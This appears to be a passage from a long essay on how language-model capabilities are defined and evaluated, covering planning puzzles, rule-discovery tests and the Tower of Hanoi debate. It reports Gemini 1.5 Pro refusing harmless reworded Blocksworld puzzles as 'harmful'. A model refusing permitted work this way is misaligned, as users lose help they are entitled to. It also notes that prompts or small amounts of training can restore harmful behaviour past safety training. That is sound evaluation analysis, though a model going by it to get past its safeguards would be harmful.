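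Harding and Sharadin admit that the line between a model and what surrounds it is largely a convention. Their rule is that whatever testers hold fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. When the software around a model becomes especially complex, they consider it appropriate to treat the two together as a new model.

This account helps interpret the results from the harnesses described earlier. OpenAI's two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games come from the same model under different conditions, and the higher one is better evidence of what it can do. It is harder to tell whether Poetiq's harness, which made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, revealed an ability or added one. The ability was Gemini's if the model could already check its work and only needed the opportunity, but it belonged to the combination if the harness contributed a method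 of its own. Chen and colleagues have useful terms for these cases. They call the finished model a "trained system", the model with access to resources such as the internet an "embedded system", and the model and its resources taken as one unit a "distributed system".

This distinction also matters in safety testing. If a content filter catches every harmful answer a model produces, then on Harding and Sharadin's account the model still has the general ability to produce such answers, although the filtered product can't deliver them. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court without a racquet has the general ability to serve but can't serve now. A company that sells only the filtered product may care most about what the product can do, but anyone who steals the model gets it without the filter.

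An ability can also be useful even if it is narrower than the general claim. An auctioneer who only handles vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him, and a model with stored answers may serve customers well if they never ask anything new.

### Comparing two models

Harding and Sharadin would compare two models under the conditions in which each does best, rather than give both the same prompt. Using the same prompt can be unfair because the same conditions can hold one model back more than the other, as Firestone argues about people and machines. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, Harding and Sharadin would rely on the check that a model is trying to do the task.

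Percy Liang and colleagues did the opposite in HELM, a large evaluation project from 2022. They used the same prompts for every model because they considered prompts part of user behavior. Each policy suits a different purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot for untrained staff should care how it responds to ordinary prompts, while someone worried that a model could help design a toxin should care how it responds to the best prompts an expert could find.

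When testers search for the conditions under which a model does best, they favour the models they search longer for, and they can mistake luck for ability. A model that guesses at 20 yes-or-no questions gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time. If testers try 100 prompts and the guesses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one prompt reaches that score. Testers can correct for both problems by putting the same search effort into each model and then testing its best prompt on new problems.

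### Can a model try?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents. A glass is disposed to break when struck, but it has no abilities. If language models aren't agents either, it may seem a mistake to ask what they would do if they tried.

Harding and Sharadin reply that people already speak this way about things that plainly aren't agents, such as enzymes that can't digest certain proteins. They add that nothing depends on the word "trying". This answer seems good enough, because step 4 needs only outputs and altered inputs, and a pocket calculator would pass it. But readers may still take "trying" in its everyday sense and suppose that a model that failed the check was being lazy.

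A model that never tries is a harder case for this account. Developers use human ratings to train models away from harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, not how often it succeeds when it tries. The right prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back, which supports their view. But if the training worked so well that no prompt ever led to an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability. The conditional could still be true, because the model might succeed if it tried.

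Harding and Sharadin suggest an amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that the agent have a "practically available" action that would lead to success if she tried it. For a language model, availability would depend on how probable the relevant outputs are. This is sensible in principle, but no tester can try every prompt. When a model refuses every request in a test, there are no attempts to count at step 4, and the accurate result is "no attempts observed", which is a weaker claim than "unable".

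### Does training reveal an ability or create it?

Harding and Sharadin identify a model partly by its learned numbers, so on their account further training, strictly speaking, produces a new model. They add that if a very small amount of further training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. How much training is too much for that inference is an open question, and researchers disagree about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

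Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that it can create abilities. They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step chain with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 0.17. In the experiments, success on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

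By this arithmetic, a modest gain on each step can produce a large gain on the whole chain. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on the threshold chosen. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's chance of solving it is below about 0.023, a figure they derive from seeing no success in 128 tries. A model with a chance of 0.0024 would fail all 128 tries about 73% of the time, but it would succeed about once in 400 tries, so a few thousand tries before the training would have revealed the "new" ability.

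Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the other side. They brought out mathematical skill without training the model they tested. They compared a small model's internal activity before and after its later training, then added a corresponding adjustment to a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, while it ran. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% achieved by the version that had received the later training. Much of the skill must already have been in the larger model, though the adjustment carried something over from the small model's training.

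Both findings can be right. Training that makes unreliable steps reliable brings out skills the model already had, and it also lets the model finish chains of steps that it almost never finished before. Finishing them is a new ability for a user with one try, but it may not be new for a safety tester who must consider an attacker with thousands of tries.

### Who decides what is reliable enough?

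The definition needs a threshold for reliability but doesn't supply one. Harding and Sharadin say the threshold depends on the ability, and that for one like producing hate speech, success in any situation may be cause for concern.

The choice of measure can change whether a model is judged to have a capability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions that models answer correctly in at least one of several wordings with the share they answer correctly in all of them. For the models tested, the ordinary score from one wording lay between the two, and the "at least one" share was substantially higher. That share overstates what a user can get from a model, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wording worked. It is more informative about whether the model has the knowledge at all. Whoever will rely on the result should choose the measure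 and the threshold before seeing the scores.

### Four definitions from 2026

Several groups have since written definitions that are easier to calculate. Judged by the three conditions, they have different gaps.

| A capability is... | Reliability | Competence and performance | Non-coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| average success above a baseline, over problems and prompts | Weak, if the baseline is low | No | Half of the check for trying |
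| a minimum chance of success on each problem | Weak | No | No |
| stable behaviour across groups of similar problems | Yes | Partly | No |
| success with earlier steps missing, supplied or corrupted | Measured, but with no threshold | Yes, for the earlier steps | Partly |

Balasubramanian and colleagues say a model has a capability if its mean score, over a range of problems and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. An average can hide a complete failure in one task family, as it did for System B and its train timetables. Averaging over prompts also counts bad prompts against the model, although the paper separately recognises "latent" abilities that the right prompt can bring out. The wording requirement covers only the half of the check for trying that concerns irrelevant changes. Without the half that concerns relevant changes, a model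 that has memorised the answers can pass, since it may recognise a question in any wording.

Wang and colleagues define capability one problem at a time. A model can solve a problem if each try has at least a 12.5% chance of success, which is an average of one success in eight tries. This avoids the problem with averages, but the threshold is low. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses has a 25% chance of success and would count as capable. The definition also leaves out how the model reached the answer and whether a better prompt would help. The experiment was sounder than the definition, because its problems required the model to work out a result in algebraic systems chosen to be absent from the training data.

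Li and colleagues treat a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar problems. The problems in a group share the kind of information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of the answer. Repeated success within a group is good evidence of reliability. Labelling the form of the answer separately also helped them trace the fall on BBH to a missing stop signal. They treat contamination only as one source of noise in the score, so consistently memorised answers would look like a stable capability.

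Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, come closest to Pfungst's method of changing one thing at a time. They study models that take images and video as well as text. Suppose a model has to add up the dice in a photograph. They would test it first unaided, then with the correct number for each die, then with wrong numbers. They call its success rates in these conditions natural, intrinsic and resilience capability. If the model does badly unaided but well with the correct numbers, the problem is in reading the dice.

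Across 12 models, average success on tasks classed as cognitive rose from 0.41 to 0.72 when the models received correct answers to the earlier steps. On spatial tasks it rose only from 0.56 to 0.67. On an ordinary score, the models would have seemed worst at the cognitive tasks, although more than half of their errors there came from earlier steps. Even wrong answers improved performance on cognitive tasks for 10 of the 12 models, compared with no help. The correct answers may therefore have helped partly by showing the models which steps to take, so the rise to 0.72 doesn't measure only what they could do once they had the right facts.

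## Blocksworld and Numberwang: reworded problems and invented rules

Eggsyntax's essay series *General Reasoning in LLMs* describes an attempt to find problems that separate reasoning from recall. In June 2024, the first essay, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, gave three pieces of evidence that language models might not be general reasoners. The models did badly at stacking blocks, scheduling trips and meetings, and solving Chollet's ARC puzzles. The scheduling evidence became much weaker almost immediately, when a reader pointed out that the study behind it had many errors. The block-stacking evidence was stronger because researchers had given models the same problems in two vocabularies.

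### Three blocks and 96 answers

Blocksworld is a family of planning problems that AI researchers have used since the 1970s. The solver has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, B onto C and then A onto B. Researchers usually count lifting a block and setting it down as separate actions, so this solution has six actions. A solver that puts A on B as soon as A is clear will have to take it off again, because B can't move with A on top of it.

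Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has long argued that language models can't plan, posted this problem online with a model's wrong answer. Eggsyntax tried a different model, which answered correctly. Eggsyntax then ran the problem 96 times, and the model was right 76 times and wrong six times. The other 14 answers were arguable because they relied on moving more than one block at once, for example by putting A on B and lifting the pair onto C. The question hadn't ruled this out.

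The model solves the problem 79% of the time under strict marking and 94% under lenient marking, so whether it can solve the problem has no yes-or-no answer. The difference in marking matters more if someone needs ten right answers in a row. If the runs are independent, the chance of that is about 10% under strict marking and 52% under lenient marking.

Eggsyntax thought that unreliable success and complete failure had different implications for future models. Larger models had regularly improved on success rates like 79%, but if no model ever solved a certain kind of problem, the whole approach might be unable to solve it. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had argued to Patel that unreliability explained most of the trouble with long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task less than half the time, and a small improvement per step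 would raise that above half.

### The same logic in other words

Kambhampati's group also had a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of every problem but changes the words. Blocks become "objects", and one object can "feast" another. Every plan for the original problem still works once its words are replaced in the same way. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it treats names as arbitrary labels.

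In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave language models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the ordinary models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% when the problems were plainly worded. When the blocks and actions were given other names, none of the ordinary models solved even 5%. The researchers concluded that the models were retrieving something close to text they had seen before. Renaming shouldn't affect a solver that works from the stated rules, but it removes the cues for one that recalls text about blocks. Eggsyntax considered the result the strongest evidence that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, since they might do better at the plain version only because they had seen more examples of it.

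But eggsyntax also objected, in a footnote, that the replacement words work against ordinary English, as when a prompt gives "pain object" as a fact. A further version used random strings such as "aqcjuuehivl8auwt", which most people would find almost unreadable. The low scores might therefore reflect trouble with reading, much as Wason's students failed a problem about letters and numbers that people could solve when it was set in a bar. Eggsyntax wanted someone to repeat the test with replacements that made sense in English. The new version could, for example, describe cars parked in dead-end lanes, where only the last car in can drive out.

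The behaviour of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro supports the objection. It refused to answer the Mystery problems, saying that answering would be harmful. It was evidently responding to the everyday meaning of the words, so its refusals don't show whether it could plan.

Another result counts against the objection. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a translation back into block language to the prompt, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems, compared with about 4% at best without the translation and about 34% when the problems were in plain words. If unfamiliar words had been the only obstacle, the translation should have closed most of the gap between 4% and 34%, because language models translate well. The result isn't decisive, since a solver using a glossary still has more to keep track of than one given the problem in plain words.

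### What o1-preview changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. Within a week Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% in plain words and 52.8% in the Mystery version. They also made a new disguise out of random strings, in case the published one was in the training data. Earlier models had scored zero on such problems, but o1-preview solved 37.3% of them, which contamination by the published disguise can't explain.

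The random-string results also bear on eggsyntax's objection. If misleading English had been the main obstacle, o1-preview should have done better with meaningless strings than with words like "feast", but it did worse. However, the researchers also switched from ordinary sentences to a formal planning language, which could have affected the results.

The model did much worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 actions. Douglas and Bricken's argument can't explain a drop this large if the chance of a slip at each action stays the same. Even if every short problem had needed only two actions, which would make the slip rate as high as the first result allows, the model should have solved about 64% of 40-action problems. Either each action is harder when there are more blocks to track, or the model ran out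 of room to reason. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that the length of its reasoning was capped, because it levelled off on harder problems.

They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that no plan could meet. The model recognized 27 of them as impossible and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. For the other 19, it returned an empty plan without explanation. With random strings, it made the opposite mistake, calling 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. These results suggest that it often produced something that looked like a plan without checking that the plan reached the goal.

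The researchers emphasized cost and guarantees. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, against less than $2 for any of the ordinary models. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), Eggsyntax responded with some exasperation at what looked like shifting standards. Cost matters to anyone choosing a planner, but it doesn't show whether a model can reason. Eggsyntax accepted that o1-preview used far more computing than its predecessors, but argued that this was also irrelevant to whether language models could reason at all. That seems right, although the failures on long and impossible problems are evidence about how well they could reason.

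Eggsyntax published forecasts with the first essay and revised them in November 2024. Three of the forecasts are about a score of 85% on ARC, the score required for its main prize.

| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with tools | 60% | 75% |
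| The generation after that reaches 85% with tools | 75% | 90% |
| The current approach, with tools, leads to original AI research | 65% | 80% |

Raising the first forecast to 100% was a little generous, because that forecast was about scale and o1-preview's gains probably came more from a new kind of training. On the series page, eggsyntax has since raised the last forecast further, to an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected.

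Looking back in December 2025, eggsyntax said that when sceptics name an ability that models lack, the next generation usually has it. This pattern is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it is weaker evidence of general reasoning, because developers may train models on whatever kind of problem sceptics have just made famous.

### Language models against planning programs

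Later tests used much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems for each of eight kinds of planning problem from an international competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 actions. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved, according to the revised version of the study.

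| System | Plain | Disguised | Disguised as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |

The planner Scorpion Maidu had won one of the competition's main tracks. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the plain problems and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. Scorpion Maidu ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit, while the models needed far more computing power.

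The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often identified the disguised puzzles from their structure alone. It consistently recognized four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and never recognized the other four. But recognition gave no visible advantage. With the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its success had depended on remembering familiar puzzles, the disguise should have hurt it more on the kinds it didn't recognize.

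Gemini's total combines uneven results. It solved 44 of 45 plain problems about making sandwiches for children, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On plain problems about planning the work of planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who needed plans for rovers would be better off with Scorpion Maidu.

In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 did even better against conventional planners, solving all 48 Blocksworld problems while two planners solved 22 and 13. But the researchers chose the problems to strain the planners and limited each attempt to five minutes. The result shows that GPT-5.2 could solve large problems, and is weaker evidence about which method is better in general.

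In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether models find the shortest plan. They tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro. In their main problems, the solver had to uncover certain blocks in separate towers and stack them. The first wanted block stays where it is. Moving each of the other wanted blocks onto the stack takes two actions, as does removing each block in the way. If three wanted blocks have five, four and two blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 11 + 2 × 2 = 26 actions.

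The researchers also turned the problems into abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks, tables or stacking. Gemini still found shortest plans, but it began to fail occasionally at around 90 wanted blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. With ordinary block descriptions, it found shortest plans for more than 100. So Gemini did not rely entirely on familiar words, though they helped.

When only one block has to be dug out of each tower, the solver can deal with each tower separately. When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. It seems to have had a very good method for the simpler arrangement and a cruder one for the other. Even in the simpler arrangement, the figures imply that most of its valid plans were longer than necessary, which is hard to reconcile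 with the paper's claim of "near-perfect precision".

Wording still strongly affects the performance of weaker models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% when all of them were replaced. The problems were otherwise identical, so the new names must have caused the drop. But this experiment can't settle the dispute about Mystery Blocksworld, because the success rate would fall whether the model had memorised familiar examples or had trouble reading the new names.

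The best language models can now plan even when a problem is reworded. A sceptic can still say that stacking blocks is a familiar puzzle under any name. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved it with a well-known method, taking every tower apart and building the goal from the table up. To see whether a model can cope with unfamiliar rules, testers have to give it rules it hasn't met or make it work them out.

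### Wason's number game

For the next experiment, Eggsyntax took the second route and borrowed the design from Peter Wason, the inventor of the card task. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Wason's original 1960 study, in which he told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, he told them whether it fitted.

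The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and to try sets that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, so they became more confident in a wrong rule. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found it. Those six had tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

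Psychologists came to call this habit confirmation bias but, as *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes, Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing examples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake. Suppose the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers going up by two". The sequence 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule, so testing it refutes the guess. Such tests are useless only when the guess is narrower than the rule, as it usually was in Wason's study.

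### Numberwang

In January 2025, eggsyntax and ncase published *Numberwang*, a pilot study. They wrote 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and picked ten of varying difficulty. The easiest was Wason's own rule. Another required the list to contain an odd number of odd numbers.

Each of 11 language models saw three lists that fitted a rule. In each round, it proposed hypotheses and five new lists to test them, and was told which ones fitted. It could continue for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer. The prompt included instructions to consider several hypotheses and look for tests that could prove them wrong. Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked the lists and assessed, leniently, whether the final answer matched the rule.

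The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four models found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found the most, with four.

In one of o1-preview's failures, the rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime, and the examples had five, three and seven items. The model tried lists of three, then single items and an empty list, then pairs. It concluded that any list of at least two whole numbers was acceptable. This guess fitted all the evidence it had gathered about whole numbers, but the model hadn't varied the length enough. A list of four would have fitted the guess and refuted it. This was not Wason's trap, because the guess was broader than the rule.

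In other cases the models showed confirmation bias despite the instructions. Some kept a failing hypothesis by adding exceptions to it, and the smaller models made arithmetic mistakes.

Other failures had little to do with discovering rules. In about a quarter of cases a model, usually a small one, didn't produce its answer in the format the software required. On average, two of each model's ten conversations ended in an unrecoverable formatting error. But excluding those conversations would raise the average success rate only from 11% to about 14%, so these errors don't explain most of the poor scores.

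Each model had only one conversation per rule, which makes the ranking unreliable. A model with a 30% chance on each rule would find four or more of the ten rules about 35% of the time, so the difference between Claude and o1-preview could easily be luck. Claude scored 30% on two reruns. Eggsyntax and ncase had refined the prompt mostly by trying it on Claude, which may have favoured Claude, and Claude marked its own answers.

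The rules weren't all new either. In the well-known hailstone sequence, an even number is followed by half its value, and an odd number by three times its value plus one. One rule in the pilot multiplied by five instead of three. The models did better on it than eggsyntax and ncase had expected, perhaps because the models had seen many descriptions of the original sequence.

It is hard to say how people would have done. *Numberwang* cites a human success rate of about 20% from Wason's study, which matches the six in 29 who were right first time. But those people saw one misleading example and were tested on only the easiest rule. Eggsyntax and ncase played four informal rounds against each other and found every rule in two to eleven turns. A reader suspected that Claude could solve at least 70% of the 60 rules with better prompts and tools, such as a way to write a hypothesis as a short program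 and check it against every list so far. Eggsyntax put the chance of reaching that within a day or two at about 30%.

Later studies with more games confirm that the way models test their guesses affects their success. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 number games on each of 11 models and model settings. For the six that reason at length before answering, prompts encouraging them to try opposites or counterexamples raised average success from 42% to 56%. In some of the original failures, the models were therefore able to find the rule but needed a prompt that suggested a better way to look for it.

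Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced numbers with categories of words, because Wason's game is probably in the models' training data. A model might be given three unusual vertebrates and have to work out that the category is "animal". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of 100 games, and models that tested more examples that didn't fit their current guess generally did better. But animals and whole numbers are both familiar material, so neither study shows how models handle an unfamiliar world.

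### Worlds made of zorples

*Numberwang* also described a larger experiment that would use as little familiar material as possible. A computer would randomly generate small worlds, with invented names for the objects, their properties and the actions that can be performed on them. One world might contain eight objects called zorples, each of which has a number called its zibblosity and either is or isn't "quizzleplistic". The model can "splorficate" or "wuzzle" a zorple, and has to work out what these actions do.

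Suppose splorficating a zorple doubles its zibblosity. The model asks an automated assistant to splorficate a zorple with a zibblosity of 3, and the assistant reports that it is now 6. This fits both doubling and adding three. Splorficating a zorple with a zibblosity of 5 would distinguish the two rules, because doubling gives 10 and adding three gives 8. The model should then try both quizzleplistic and non-quizzleplistic zorples, in case that property changes the effect. At the end, the testers could ask the model to predict the results of new experiments or to write down the laws.

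This design has several advantages over the pilot. The model can't have read about zorples, and the testers can make the world harder by adding objects and laws. They also planned to avoid worlds with the same structure as real ones, which would have guarded against the kind of recognition that Corrêa and colleagues later found in Gemini. Doubling is a familiar idea, so success would show that a model can find and combine familiar operations in an unfamiliar setting, which is about as much as one could ask of a person.

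Eggsyntax asked readers to predict the outcome and to say in advance whether a surprise would change their minds. This was sensible, because it is harder to explain away a result after saying what it would mean.

The experiment was due to finish in 2025. Eggsyntax has since said that models could work out the laws of new toy worlds up to some level of complexity, though not very reliably. The full report was still unpublished in December 2025, and the series page lists it as forthcoming. Without success rates or the complexity at which models began to fail, other people can't judge how strong the evidence is. Eggsyntax nonetheless considers the question answered, partly because research by the evaluation group METR suggests that models tend to become reliable at things they first do unreliably.

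### Published tests with hidden laws

Other researchers have published tests built on the same idea. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one of them, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task changes a known law, and the model has to choose experiments and recover the new equation. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model that recites the textbook law gets the answer wrong, much as Clever Hans tapped the wrong number when Pfungst gave him false signals.

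*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places models in simulated worlds with hidden force laws and a limited number of experimental rounds. The model has to predict new motions and also give an explanation of the law that satisfies a human-written rubric, which makes it harder to pass by fitting a curve to the data. In a second mode, the model sees results and proposes laws but doesn't choose the experiments. Comparing the two modes shows how much the model's choice of experiments helps or hurts it, which Numberwang couldn't show.

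*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested 12 models in worlds with altered physical laws, where they could handle objects and build tools. The models had no research task and no hint that anything was unusual, and only one made any discoveries. This tests both whether a model starts an investigation without being asked and whether it can complete one, so the other 11 might have found some of the laws if the prompt had asked for them.

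*DiG-bench* (2026) uses 70 handmade games in which both the rules and the goal are hidden. At least one person has solved each game on their first encounter with it, although many others may have failed. The designers aimed for games at the edge of what current models can do, so low scores partly reflect that choice. In a separate test, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the true rules of each game. If a model that failed a game wins when given the rules, its difficulty was in discovering them, but if it still loses, there is another problem.

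*Schema* (2026) describes a harness for unfamiliar environments like these. The software makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program's predictions and revise it when they fail. With this harness, the model solved all 21 of the public games. The method resembles what the reader of *Numberwang* proposed in January 2025, and it gives the model a way of working without revealing the rules of any game. Most of the 70 games remain private, and success on those would be stronger evidence because nobody could have adjusted the harness to suit them.

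## Tower of Hanoi: raising the difficulty until the system fails

Testers can also keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and make it bigger until the system fails. Six researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They reported that leading models solved small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size, and concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and within weeks other researchers had found faults in the experiment, though some of their replies also had faults.

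### Four puzzles that grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first peg and the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a one-row board by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld with three stacks. In each puzzle, the researchers varied the number of disks, checkers, actor–agent pairs or blocks.

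"The Illusion of Thinking" favours puzzles over mathematics benchmarks, partly because models may have seen the benchmark problems in training. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the newer one, which suggests such contamination. Puzzles also let a tester choose any size and have a program check every move.

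The study mainly compared models that write out long reasoning before answering with close relatives that don't. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine.

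Two other findings surprised the researchers. The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse it got shorter again, although the models had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it, even though following an algorithm should be easier than devising one.

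### A longer answer is not a harder problem

To move a stack of N disks, you move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a total of 2^N − 1. But one simple procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks. You alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

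A solution counts only if every move is legal, so small error rates compound quickly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of nine such puzzles, makes the same point. The table shows the chance of a flawless solution if errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
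| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks but only 2% of the time with twelve, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Cutting its error rate to a tenth would delay this drop by only three or four disks. A solver that knows the method but occasionally slips should therefore show a steep drop in success as disks are added.

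But a constant error rate per move doesn't quite fit Apple's data. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after 40 to 50 moves, which suggests an error rate of about 2%. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time.

Asking the models for a longer solution apparently made them worse at the beginning of it, perhaps partly because of the shortened reasoning. The first 127 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the whole seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved Hanoi puzzles of roughly 100 moves more than half the time, so they seem to have failed in the larger puzzle on moves they could often make in the smaller one. Claude got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk puzzle but fewer than 50 of the twelve-disk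 one, even though the shortest solutions to both begin with the same 1,023 moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the effect of the number of moves separately from the number of disks. They always used ten disks and varied how many of the first moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be wrong, and told the models exactly how to work out which disk to move. Two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 did well when asked for a few moves, but their accuracy collapsed when they were asked for many. Since the puzzle and the rule stayed the same, adding moves was enough to cause the collapse.

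Raju and Netrapalli found that a model of independent slips fitted their data poorly. In their own model, small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that picks out relevant earlier tokens, until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise level, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy over c moves is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If accuracy is 99% over 50 moves, the formula gives 68% over 100 moves, 25% over 200 and 7% over 400, while independent slips would give 98%, 96% and 92%.

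This explains how a model can be nearly perfect up to some length and then fail abruptly without reaching any limit in its understanding. The good fit doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, because a different assumption about how fast the errors grow fitted about as well, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula also doesn't explain why models made mistakes so early in the larger puzzles.

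### Lawsen's reply and its own mistakes

Alex Lawsen published the quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing these puzzles. They have since dropped them, and noted that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. The impossible cases were therefore an error but didn't cause the collapse.

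Lawsen went further and said that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution, but gave no evidence that the models had recognised this. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible" too. A model that labels every large puzzle impossible will be right about the puzzle with six pairs and wrong about the one with five. A test needs both solvable and unsolvable puzzles to distinguish recognising that a puzzle is impossible from giving up on it.

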